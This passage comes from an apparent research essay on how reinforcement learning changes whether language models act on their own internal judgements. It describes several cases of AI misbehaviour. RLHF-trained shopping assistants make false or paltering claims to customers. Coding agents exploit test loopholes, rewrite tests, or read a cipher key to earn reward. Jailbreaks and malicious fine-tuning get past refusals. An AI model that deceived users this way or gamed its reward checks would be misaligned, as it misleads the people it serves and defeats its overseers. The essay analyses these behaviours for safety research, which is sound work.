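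The reward required a correct number inside a particular answer wrapper, which the original model usually left out. On one problem it correctly worked out the answer, 7, and got no credit because the wrapper was missing. Scoring the format and the answer separately shows where the gain came from:

| Share of responses | Original model | Original model with steering | After reinforcement learning |
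|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the wrapper | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| In the wrapper | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Correct, ignoring format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

In the toy policy, this is mostly growth in *b*. The model became more likely to use the wrapper on every problem, regardless of what it represented about the answer. The method would also tend to miss a change in readout, where training makes the model rely more on an unchanged judgement. It measures how active each feature is, so the dictionary would show such a change only indirectly, through later features that the judgement drives.

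Another 2,000 steps of training did improve the mathematics, raising accuracy ignoring format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du, Tang and colleagues also found a set of features that arithmetic depends on. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added. In the trained model these features stay active throughout a solution, whereas in the original they fade. Reward training can therefore teach a model to sustain a computation that previously faded, as well as strengthen a readout.

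The team also looked at 29 problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, 23.5% of random attempts at these problems succeeded, but the model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts. Training made it produce those solutions more reliably. The model may have learned to use its own judgement better, or it may have shifted towards a more careful style in general.

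### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought and often backtrack, dropping one approach to try another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues asked where this behaviour comes from. They ran the same reasoning texts through Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. They collected activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the overall average to get a direction.

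Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither that direction nor the reasoning model's own version had this effect on the base model. The two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so both models seem to represent much the same thing, but only the reasoning model backtracks in response. The direction doesn't simply raise the probability of the word "wait". Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to showing a stronger readout, because it tests the same intervention before and after training and finds the signal in both models.

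It is less clear that the signal is a judgement. When Ward and colleagues used the direction as a probe, it was active across much of the text and didn't cleanly predict backtracking. Adding random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though less than adding the direction did. They suspect that several signals together determine when the model backtracks. The reasoning model learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, so the result shows that training can give an existing signal a new effect, but not that reward caused the change here.

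Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation across nine pairs of base and reasoning models. For each pair, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, a classifier taken from the reasoning model selects a behaviour, such as checking a result or backtracking, and the hybrid adds a vector for that behaviour to the base model's activations. For reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in maths scores between the base and reasoning models, while steering only around 5 to 12% of tokens. For those trained by imitation, it closed 11%.

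The team concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, whereas imitation installs new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning is well supported, although the reasoning model supplies the timing in the hybrid. Judgement would matter for timing, since a model should backtrack when its current approach looks wrong. The experiment doesn't establish whether the timing depends on a judgement the base model already had.

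The second half needs more caution. The model that Ward and colleagues studied is one of the imitation-trained models here, and its hybrid recovered almost nothing. The base model already had a direction that triggers backtracking in the reasoning model, but adding that direction to the base model had no effect. If imitation gives old signals new effects, steering the base model will fail even though the signals are already there. A low hybrid score therefore doesn't show whether training added a new mechanism or a new readout of an existing signal. For the same reason, this result doesn't conflict with the maze study, where imitation worked about as well as reward.

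If training makes models more responsive to signs of failure, they should recover from mistakes more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered after failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary instruction-following models on tasks where step-by-step work helps. On LogiQA2, which the study classes as a pattern-matching task, the ordinary models recovered more often. This evidence comes only from outputs, so the reasoning models may have responded more to the same signs of failure or noticed more of them.

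### A correctness signal in Countdown

The arithmetic game Countdown makes it easier to distinguish a better judgement from a stronger readout. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, so a short program can check every answer. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the game, rewarding correct answers and the right format. The model learned to list attempts and mark each one as working or not. A probe could predict each mark just before the model wrote it, with accuracy above 90% in most layers.

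Steering the model along the probe's direction could make it announce a solution it had not found or reject one it had. Switching off as few as three of its 576 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, could stop it from recognising a correct solution. The trained model's internal judgement of an attempt therefore affects what it writes about that attempt. Lee and colleagues found similar components in the base model, so at least some of the machinery behind this effect predates reinforcement learning. Measuring how much training strengthened the effect would require applying the same steering to the base and trained models.

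In a student project at Stanford, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (June 2026), Yeung and Ramaswamy used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and got what looks like the opposite result. They probed the model's activations at the end of its reasoning, just before it answered. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on correct answers raised the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.980, but steering along the probe's direction improved accuracy no more than steering in a random direction.

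The rise in AUROC is good evidence that an existing signal became clearer. A probe fitted before reward training scored 0.953 on the trained model, higher than on the original model. Part of the improvement may come from the attempts themselves, since a better model could produce answers that are easier to sort. AUROC also rose only at the end of the reasoning. At phrases that express confidence, such as "this works", it fell from 0.887 to 0.852.

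The steering result is weaker evidence about the readout than it seems. Yeung and Ramaswamy measured whether steering made the answers correct, but making a model more confident in its answer doesn't make it better at arithmetic. If the model acts on its judgement, more confidence should make it stop and answer, and less should make it keep searching. They also steered after the reasoning had ended, too late to affect the search. Lee and colleagues steered just before the verdict and measured the verdict, which is closer to what this judgement would control.

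They also tested whether a "correct" signal remained inside the model when it gave a wrong answer. The model often gave several answers in one attempt, and in 490 attempts it replaced a correct first answer with a wrong final one. If the model still represented the first answer as correct, the probe's score might have stayed high, but the average fell from 0.856 at the first answer to 0.154 at the last. That is not far above the 0.088 for attempts whose first and last answers were both wrong. The signal followed the current answer, with no sign of a hidden correct one.

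These scores also mean that the model gave its final answer even though its internal state indicated that the answer was probably wrong. Using the probe to choose among the answers within each attempt raised accuracy from 57.4% to 66.1%, close to the 67.1% possible with perfect choices. The judgement was therefore accurate enough to prevent most of these errors, but the model didn't use it to choose its final answer. During training, the software cut attempts off after the first answer, so reward never depended on whether the model replaced that answer. The toy policy predicts no change in a readout for a decision that training never covers, so this result is not a failure of reward to strengthen a readout.

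### Rewarding the judgement itself

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score as the reward, so the reward always agreed with the measured judgement. For about 30 steps, the probe's score and the model's accuracy stayed close. By the end of the run, the score had reached 0.99, while accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%.

The probe had learned from attempts in which correct answers tended to come with orderly writing. In a second run, which started from the model before outcome training, every attempt eventually used at least three of seven stock features, such as numbered steps and phrases like "let me". Only 15% of the outcome-trained model's attempts did. The correlation between this style and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. A language model writes the text that its judgement responds to, so it can earn reward by writing text that raises the judgement as well as by acting on the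 judgement it already has. The toy policy can't do the former because its judgement is fixed for each problem.

After the first of these runs, the same steering experiment gave a different result, which Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret as the direction starting to affect behaviour. These are the accuracies at the middle steering strength:

| Model | No steering | Along the probe's direction | In a random direction |
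|---|---|---|---|
| After training on correct answers | 57.7% | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| After training on the probe's score | 23.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |

The reported effect of +0.08 is the difference between the last two columns in the bottom row. Steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy by less than two points, so most of the effect comes from the random direction lowering accuracy. With 97 attempts per condition, the difference has a standard error of about six points, and its sign reverses at the highest steering strength. A second direction, which also predicted correctness but which training had not targeted, showed no effect. These results are weak evidence that reward strengthens the readout of whatever it agrees with.

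Multiplying the probe's score by the real check avoided the collapse. A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, however high the probe scored it. Accuracy on the model's first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the real check alone. The difference was not significant when the students counted one attempt per problem.

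## When reward conflicts and the judgement stops governing action

Reward can also favour an answer that the model's judgement counts against. If training then makes the model give that answer, the judgement may still make the answer less likely, but not by enough to prevent it (outweighing), or it may no longer affect the answer at all (disconnection). Both can produce the same rise in bad answers, so that rise doesn't show which one has happened.

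### A shopping assistant trained to please

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, acting as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features of three products. The customer could see only the prices and had to ask about everything else. The team varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had a listing that didn't specify. Another language model classified the assistant's statements about that feature as positive, negative or uncertain.

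The team compared each model with a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards responses that evaluators prefer. Here a larger language model stood in for the evaluators. It played the customer and chose between two conversations before finding out whether the product met its requirement. A positive claim could therefore earn reward whether or not it was true. These are the shares of positive claims for Llama-3-8b:

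| The cheapest product | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Has a listing that doesn't specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one conversation, a customer needed a microwave with a quick-start button, and the listing for the cheapest of the three options didn't mention one. Before training, the assistant named the two microwaves that had the button and said the third listing was unclear. After training, it told the customer that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

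Liang and colleagues conclude that training left the model's beliefs largely intact but made it "uncommitted" to reporting them. If they are right, the model's judgement and the reward clearly conflicted. But a model can be uncommitted in either of the two ways above, and their main measure doesn't distinguish between them.

### The Bullshit Index

The measure takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it, but a bullshitter doesn't care either way. Liang and colleagues turned this into a number by comparing what a model believes with what it claims. To find the belief, they asked the model a separate yes-or-no question about the product and recorded the probability, *p*, that it gave to "yes". The claim, *y*, is 1 if the assistant told the customer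 that the product had the feature and 0 if it didn't. Then

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σₚ) · √(q(1−q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief when the model makes the claim, μ₀ is the average when it doesn't, σₚ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of cases in which it makes the claim. *r* is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An index near 1 means that claims are unrelated to beliefs, while one near 0 means that claims either follow beliefs closely or systematically contradict them. The formula ignores the sign of the correlation, so the team also recommends checking it.

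Training raised the index from 0.379 to 0.665, so the correlation fell from about 0.62 to about 0.34. This could mean that the judgement was becoming disconnected from the model's claims, but a correlation also falls when a model makes the same claim nearly all the time, whatever the reason.

### The same results on the logit scale

In the toy policy, a judgement adds to or subtracts from the logit, so its effect is a difference in logits rather than percentages. This suggests that the table is better read in logits too. Liang and colleagues do not report the logits below, which are calculated from the published percentages. The calculation counts negative and uncertain statements together as "not positive".

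| The cheapest product | Logit before | Logit after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 1.95 | 3.79 | +1.85 |
| Has a listing that doesn't specify | −1.33 | 1.70 | +3.03 |
| Lacks the feature | −2.01 | 0.75 | +2.76 |
| Gap between having and lacking it | 3.96 | 3.05 | −0.91 |

The gap shrank by about a quarter (roughly 0.9, give or take 0.4, based on the published error ranges). If training had disconnected the model's claims from the facts, the gap would be zero, because the assistant would be equally positive about good and bad products. In the toy policy's terms, with *e* = 1 for a product that has the feature and −1 for one that lacks it, the readout *w* fell from 1.98 to 1.52. The general tendency to be positive, *b*, rose from about zero to 2.27.

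The assistant's rate of positive claims about products that lacked the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Changing only *b* would have raised the rate to 57%, and changing only *w* would have raised it to 17%. Most of the rise therefore comes from the general tendency to make positive claims outweighing the judgement, with a smaller part from a weaker readout of the judgement.

The smaller model shows the same pattern. Before training, Llama-2-7b made positive claims about 76.5% of the products with the feature and 18.8% of those without it. After training, those figures were 94.5% and 70.9%. Its gap fell from 2.64 to 1.95, while its general tendency rose from −0.14 to 1.87.

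These numbers also explain most of the rise in the Bullshit Index. With the readout and tendency measured before training, a policy that is certain half of the products are good and half are bad would have an index of 0.24. Raising *b* to 2.27 without changing *w* would increase the index to 0.50, even though the judgement would have exactly as much influence as before. The measured rise was 0.285, not much more than the 0.26 in this example. The study's other measure of truth-tracking, Cramér's V, measures the association between facts and claims. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269, but it can also fall when only *b* changes.

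The index also depends on how much the model's beliefs vary. On a second set of scenarios, all with explicitly bad facts, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987. A model that correctly believes the bad news in nearly every scenario has little variation in its beliefs to correlate, so it could score near 1 without being indifferent to the truth.

### Not knowing is different from knowing that it's false

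A single readout doesn't quite describe the middle row of the table. In Llama-3-8b, the gap between products with the feature and products with unclear listings shrank from 3.28 to 2.10. The gap between products with unclear listings and products without the feature didn't shrink, and may have grown, from 0.68 to 0.95. The pattern is the same in Llama-2-7b, where the first gap went from 2.43 to 1.51 and the second from 0.21 to 0.44.

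So these models seem to have become less sensitive to whether they knew the answer, but not to whether the answer was bad. "This is false" and "I have no information about this" are different judgements, and the same training can change their readouts by different amounts. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that training increased false claims more when the facts were unknown.

An increase in paltering, which means saying literally true things in order to mislead, also suggests that the trained models were still using the facts. It rose by 57.8%, more than any other form of misleading language. When a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, the trained assistant recommended the cheapest model as one that "may" meet the requirement and praised its price and bagless design, but left out that the listing didn't specify the filter. Choosing which facts to leave out takes some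 sensitivity to them. This evidence is weaker than the table, though, because another language model did the labelling, and it matched the majority of human raters on paltering only 70% of the time.

### What the table can't show

The logit calculation rules out complete disconnection in every conversation, but because it uses averages, the judgement could still be disconnected in many conversations and intact in others. Suppose that training made the model positive regardless of the facts in 64% of conversations and changed nothing in the rest. It would then make positive claims about 95% of products with the feature, 71% of those with unclear listings and 68% of those without it. The real figures were 98%, 85% and 68%. The fit is poor for unclear listings, but close enough elsewhere that such a mixture remains possible. Sampling each conversation many times would help to test this, because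 under a mixture some prompts would produce positive claims every time.

The table's rows also record facts about the product, not the model's judgement of it. Liang and colleagues measured belief only by asking the model, with no probe and no steering. Training that makes a model say yes to customers could also make it say yes when asked about its belief. Even if its answers to that question stay accurate, they only show that the judgement still affects one kind of output. Nobody has yet changed the judgement inside these models and checked whether the sales claim changes, which would settle whether the claim still depends on the judgement.

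### The training algorithm

The toy policy's equations describe policy gradients, so it matters whether these models were trained that way. *Machine Bullshit* doesn't specify, but its models come from an earlier paper, *RLHS*, in which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained both Llamas with DPO and, separately, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO is a policy gradient method from which GRPO derives. It first trains a reward model on the evaluator's choices and then uses it to reward the assistant's new responses.

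PPO and DPO both produced assistants that pleased customers but served them badly. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase from the customer's point of view, with −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Llama-2-7b averaged −0.71 after PPO and −0.51 after DPO, yet the simulated evaluator rated customer satisfaction at 0.97 and 0.95 on a scale from −1 to 1. People were misled too. Those who shopped with the DPO version of Llama-3-8b rated it 3.74 out of 5 before learning what they had bought and 2.65 afterwards.

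The two methods give different predictions for the readout. If the evaluator always prefers a positive claim and the toy policy starts at the logits measured before training, a plain policy gradient reduces the gap from 3.96 to about 2.2 by the time the policy makes positive claims about 68% of the bad products. With a KL penalty and enough training, the gap stays at 3.96, as in the earlier case where every shortcut is rewarded.

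DPO changes the readout by a slightly different rule:

change in w ∝ E[σ(−m)·y·e]

Here *y* is 1 if the evaluator prefers the positive claim and −1 if not, and *m* is proportional to how far training has already moved the policy towards the preferred answer. The sign of the change still depends on whether preference and judgement agree. But the factor π(1−π) is gone, so DPO doesn't slow down just because the policy already makes a claim nearly every time. If the evaluator always prefers the positive claim, the logits for good and bad products rise at the same rate and the gap again stays at 3.96.

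The measured gap of 3.05 falls between these predictions, so we can't infer the algorithm from it. The PPO training in *RLHS* also included a KL penalty, which would put the gap in between too. But the calculation does show that outweighing isn't unique to policy gradients. In this toy case, DPO produces a purer form of it, because DPO leaves the readout unchanged.

### Recognising harm and refusing

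When a chat model refuses a dangerous request, it seems to both recognise the request as harmful and decline it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harm separately from the direction that controls refusal. Researchers had often treated that direction as if it also represented harm.

The researchers compared a chat model's internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, which comes after a few tokens added by the chat format. The model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, which makes it hard to tell whether a state represents harm or refusal, so they looked at its mistakes. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to accept looked like other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they looked like other accepted requests.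 Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused looked like other harmless requests at first, then like other refused requests. The model therefore seems to register harm first and settle on whether to refuse a few tokens later.

The team then built a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To separate the two, the team asked after each request whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly did not.

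The first half of this result is convincing. "Certainly" usually begins a compliant reply, so the harmfulness direction can't simply be promoting words of refusal. It seems to change how the model interprets the request. The second half is less clear. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post about the work pointed out that answering "No" isn't refusing to answer. The refusal direction might leave the judgement of harm unchanged, or it might just promote words like "No". The researchers agreed that the second explanation is possible.

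To compare judgement and action without further training, they looked at jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. *HARC* (2026), a later paper, also found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reported that jailbreaks suppress both, so the judgement of harm may not always survive. It also fine-tunes models so that the two directions move together, in effect training a stronger readout of harm.

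The most relevant result on disconnection comes from fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues examined models maliciously retrained to accept harmful requests, and found that their internal signal of harm had hardly changed. A detector based on that signal still worked. The judgement can therefore survive training that reverses the behaviour it used to control. On one model, Qwen2, the same kind of detector caught 75% of the jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content.

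This is good evidence for the simple claim that the judgement stays in place, but it doesn't show what happened to the readout. The steering experiments show that the harm signal affects refusal in ordinary chat models. Only repeating them on the fine-tuned models could show whether the signal still affects refusal but is outweighed, or no longer affects it. The team also reports that fine-tuning had little effect on the refusal signal. If that holds up, the break comes between the refusal signal and the reply, and the model could comply without a change in either signal.

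This kind of retraining normally has the model imitate examples of compliance, so it isn't evidence about policy gradients. In the toy policy, though, imitation can weaken a readout too.

Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is much the same for all of them. Many judgements of harm would then act through one shared pathway. Training that weakens this pathway in one category would also weaken the effect of judgements in all the others, even if the judgements themselves didn't change. The researchers suggest this may be why a model trained to accept unsafe requests in one area can become unsafe in others, but they haven't tested it.

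### Toxic language that training bypassed

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) had earlier found something similar in GPT-2 medium, a small and much simpler model from 2019. They used DPO to make it produce less toxic text. They first trained a probe that distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy, then looked for the parts of the network whose output points in the direction the probe had found.

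Each neuron in the relevant layers has a key and a value. How strongly the neuron fires depends on how well its key matches the current state of the residual stream, and when it fires, it adds its value to the stream. The team picked out the 128 neurons whose values most closely matched the toxicity probe, and many of these values promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting just one of these values from the model's final layer lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these neurons did contribute to toxic text.

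The team made about 24,500 pairs of continuations for training, each with one ordinary and one toxic continuation. They produced the toxic ones by pushing the model's activations along the toxicity probe, so the preference data opposed almost exactly the direction they were measuring. After DPO, the toxicity score fell by more than half, to 0.208.

Yet the toxic neurons were still there. Every set of weights in the trained model, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. The neurons fired less often because small changes across many layers had shifted the residual stream, so it matched the toxic keys less closely. The team concluded that training had "bypassed" the ability to write toxic text rather than removed it. They could bring the toxic text back by reactivating the same neurons.

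Yang, Sondej and colleagues later analysed the changes neuron by neuron and found this explanation incomplete. Lower activation in toxic neurons accounts for only part of the drop in toxicity. Much of the rest comes from small changes in many other neurons, including some that suppress toxicity. The bypass is therefore spread across more neurons than the original account suggested, but it is still not a removal.

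The toxic neurons aren't strictly a judgement, since they produce toxic words and don't assess them, and the training used DPO, not policy gradients. The study is mainly useful here as a warning that a component that looks the same before and after training may have lost its effect on behaviour. In the toy policy, training changes either the encoding or the readout. In GPT-2, the weights on both sides of the toxic neurons barely moved, and behaviour changed because a slightly different signal reached them. A concept direction that stays stable during reward hacking may therefore also have lost its effect.

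### An answer the model had worked out to be wrong

Anthropic found a sharper conflict while training Claude Opus 4.6. The model sometimes worked out one answer to a problem and then kept writing another, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls answer thrashing. This often happened on problems where the answer key was wrong and training had rewarded the wrong answer.

In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24, but the answer key had 48. The model repeatedly derived 24 and then wrote 48. It noticed this each time, making remarks such as "I keep writing 48 by accident", and at one point it blamed a demon. In the end it derived 24 once more but gave 48 as its final answer.

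Anthropic used two methods to investigate where the 48 came from. The first was an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. It traced the answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. The second was an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. It described the activations at one token of the problem as recognition of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Both results suggest that the model had memorised the rewarded answer.

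This looks like outweighing. If training had disconnected the calculation from the answer, we would expect the model to simply write 48. Instead it gave 24 as its answer in some sentences and 48 in others. The toy policy produces a nearly even split when two opposing pushes on the logit are about equal. The memorised answer plays the role of the toy policy's extra feature *f*, which predicts the reward independently of the judgement.

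The toy policy also suggests why the judgement stayed strong. A model uses the result of its calculation on every mathematics problem, and most answer keys are right, so reward strengthens that readout thousands of times for each time a wrong key weakens it. On the faulty problem, the model can get the reward by memorising one answer, which leaves everything else undisturbed. If this is correct, when conflict is rare, a judgement should usually be outweighed only in a few recognisable situations, and only a common conflict should weaken its readout in general. The conflict arose in a large share of the shopping assistants' training conversations, and their readout did weaken.

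This is only one transcript, and Anthropic doesn't report removing the "48" feature to see whether the model would then answer 24, or weakening the calculation to see whether the switching would stop. Besides the model's own remarks, there is some internal evidence: a feature for panic and anxiety and another for admitting slips were active during answer thrashing. So the model had internal signals associated with something going wrong, but they didn't prevent the wrong answer. But the panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no visible distress, so it isn't a specific sign of this conflict.

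This is the only case in this section that certainly involves reinforcement learning on a reward. The GPT-2 study used DPO, malicious fine-tuning usually relies on imitation, and the shopping assistants may have been trained with either PPO or DPO. Anthropic doesn't name its algorithm, but reinforcement learning for language models nearly always uses some form of policy gradient.

A wrong answer key may not be the only cause. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports the behaviour in about 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. In one example, the model meant to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" in code but kept writing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Nothing in that example points to a faulty reward. A strong habit from any stage of training could compete with what the model has worked out. To attribute a particular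 case to reward, researchers would need to find the mislabelled problem behind it, as Anthropic did for the triangle.

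## When the model uses its judgement to exploit the reward

The simple claim leaves out reversal, in which judging an action to be wrong makes the model more likely to take it. The toy policy reaches reversal when a conflict between the reward and the model's judgement is strong and lasts. The natural place to look for reversal is a model that knows its solution is wrong, expects it to pass anyway, and submits it.

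A model that uses its judgement to exploit the reward judges both whether a solution is wrong and whether it will pass. If training has strengthened only the second judgement's influence on what the model submits, the model submits whatever it expects to pass, though judging a solution wrong may still make it slightly less likely to submit it. In that case, the second judgement outweighs the first. The first judgement's influence is reversed only if, among solutions the model is equally confident will pass, it is more likely to submit the ones it judges wrong.

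### A coding model that learns what its tests miss

Beigi and colleagues, whose model came to write that its trick was not solving the problem, studied this situation in the most detail. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on competitive programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three deliberate loopholes. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit the program early, or use a configuration file of the test framework. The researchers used a complete test suite, which did not affect the reward, to measure whether the solutions worked. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while on the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

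The team tracked three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and explaining how a solution could pass the tests while failing the task. At each checkpoint they asked the model about the same problems and solutions, and two other language models scored its answers from 0 to 5. They also looked for each ability in the model's activations just before it answered.

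| What the team measured | Step of onset, from answers | Step of onset, from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining the gap between tests and task | 103 | 96 |
| Sustained hacking (at least 25% of attempts) | 164 | |

The share of hacked solutions on which the model did well at all three, its combined score, also predicted later hacking. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high combined score were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that started at 15 to 30% but had a low score.

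The scoring gives credit for a clear assessment whether or not it is right, so the order in which the abilities passed their thresholds is less informative than it looks. Judging correctness passed its threshold at step 27, but at step 40 the model's reasoning still treated 82% of hacked solutions as correct. By step 200 it treated only 14% as correct, and the share it acknowledged as failures had risen from 11% to 74%.

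So the model got much better at recognising hacks in the same period that it began submitting them. The simple claim is only that a judgement survives conflict, but this one improved. In the toy policy, conflict erodes a judgement's encoding while the readout is positive and strengthens it once the readout is negative, because the judgement then helps the policy earn reward. The improvement therefore fits reversal, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model learned more about code and tests in general.

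The questions also gave the model some help. One asked whether "a limited proxy evaluator, such as an incomplete test harness" would accept the solution, wording that suggests the tests have gaps. The answers show what the model can work out when asked, but not necessarily what it considers while writing code. The activation measurements came from the same question prompts, so they share this weakness.

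Models do sometimes admit to cheating without a leading question. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which an agent took one. In 59.3% of them the agent identified the shortcut or questioned its method, and in 42.7% it identified the shortcut and presented it as a success. *Tmax* (2026) gives an example that nobody planted. An agent trained with reinforcement learning had to break a cipher, and instead imported the cipher's internal key. It wrote that its solution "cheats" and "I need to fix this!", then reasoned that the task didn't forbid reading the key, and submitted it. Here the judgement at first pushed the agent towards an honest solution, which looks more like outweighing than reversal. (The submission scored zero.)

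### Removing the three abilities

To test whether the three abilities affect hacking, Beigi and colleagues calculated a direction for each and removed them from the model's activations. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or a direction for coding success. Accuracy on coding problems with no evaluator hardly changed, from 0.61 to 0.59. Adding the three directions increased hacking.

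If the judgement "this is wrong" had been holding the model back, removing it should have led to more hacking. But two of the three directions concern what the tests accept and how to get past them, and a model without that knowledge would hack less regardless of how it interprets correctness. The correctness direction is also a poor test of reversal because it separates clear assessments from vague ones rather than "right" from "wrong". After the removal, the model also produced fewer partly correct solutions that pass the incomplete tests and more ordinary failures, so it seems to have become worse at passing the tests by any method.

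The experiment is good evidence that training led the model to use its judgement of what will pass the tests. It doesn't show whether the judgement "this is wrong" discourages a hack, encourages it or has no effect. To find out, researchers would need to steer the model between "right" and "wrong" while keeping its expectation of passing the same.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes something similar in a larger model, an earlier training stage of OpenAI's o3. The prompt gave an instruction but also hinted that a different answer would earn more reward. As reinforcement learning went on, the model followed the hint more often when it mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not when it mentioned a "cost" or "loss", so the model wasn't just following any obvious hint. It continued even when told that exploiting the hint would be misaligned. This fits a stronger readout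 of what will be rewarded and a weak readout of what is permitted. Reversal would mean that the warning made the model exploit the hint more.

### Changing the reward partway through training

Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when it was hacking on 40% of attempts, and continued training each copy with a different reward. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the remaining one, which made up 85 to 91% of its hacks after 60 steps. Its ability to explain that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before it started using the loophole more.

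The team trained another copy with an accurate reward, based on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, but its combined score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps the team brought back the flawed reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear in the original run.

This supports the claim that reward can change how a model uses a judgement while leaving the judgement in place. But the quick return is weaker evidence than the steady score, because the model had already learned to write the hacks, and that skill could have come back quickly whatever happened to its judgements.

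The result for random reward counts against the simple claim. In the toy policy, a reward unrelated to the judgement has no average effect on the readout or the encoding, so hacking and the combined score should have stayed about the same. Instead, the combined score fell over 70 steps from 0.74 to about 0.15, roughly the level of an honest model, and hacking fell to between 4 and 7%.

GRPO may be part of the reason, because it rescales rewards within each group, so random scores change the model as much as meaningful ones do. Many random changes could wear away a recently learned skill. A KL penalty, if the run included one, would also have pulled the model back towards its starting point. Either way, the skill didn't last by default. Accurate reward may have maintained it, since judging correctness helps a model write correct code. Random reward may also have damaged the model's ability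 to explain itself, which the score depends on, and left more of the underlying judgement intact than the score suggests.

### The shortcut score in test-rewriting models

After their early rewrites failed, the models that Wu and Tang trained spent about 15 steps trying to solve the problems honestly before they turned to the print statements that worked. The length of this honest phase depended on how much reward honest solutions earned. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update, the models went back to rewriting sooner, and sooner still when the limit was lower.

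The shortcut score rose as the models rewrote tests more often, and stayed flat in runs where they couldn't edit the tests. Similar scores for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed hacking less closely. The directions used for all three scores barely changed during training, so each score measured much the same thing throughout.

However, if every rewrite has a high shortcut score, the average will rise as rewrites become more common, whether or not the signal causes them. The signal could also represent an intention to game the metric as much as a judgement that doing so is wrong. Wu and Tang built it from pairs of sentences that describe different plans. In one pair, the first plan is to close support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, and the second is to fix the problem properly.

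Wu and Tang removed the signal whenever it was positive while the models generated their attempts in training. The final hack rate fell from 99.9% to 72.3% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 53.4% in Llama-3.2-3B. The signal therefore wasn't mainly restraining hacking, or removing it would have raised the rate. But most of the hacking remained, so the models could learn to cheat without the signal. Wu and Tang suggest that training produced hacking that bypassed the blocked direction.

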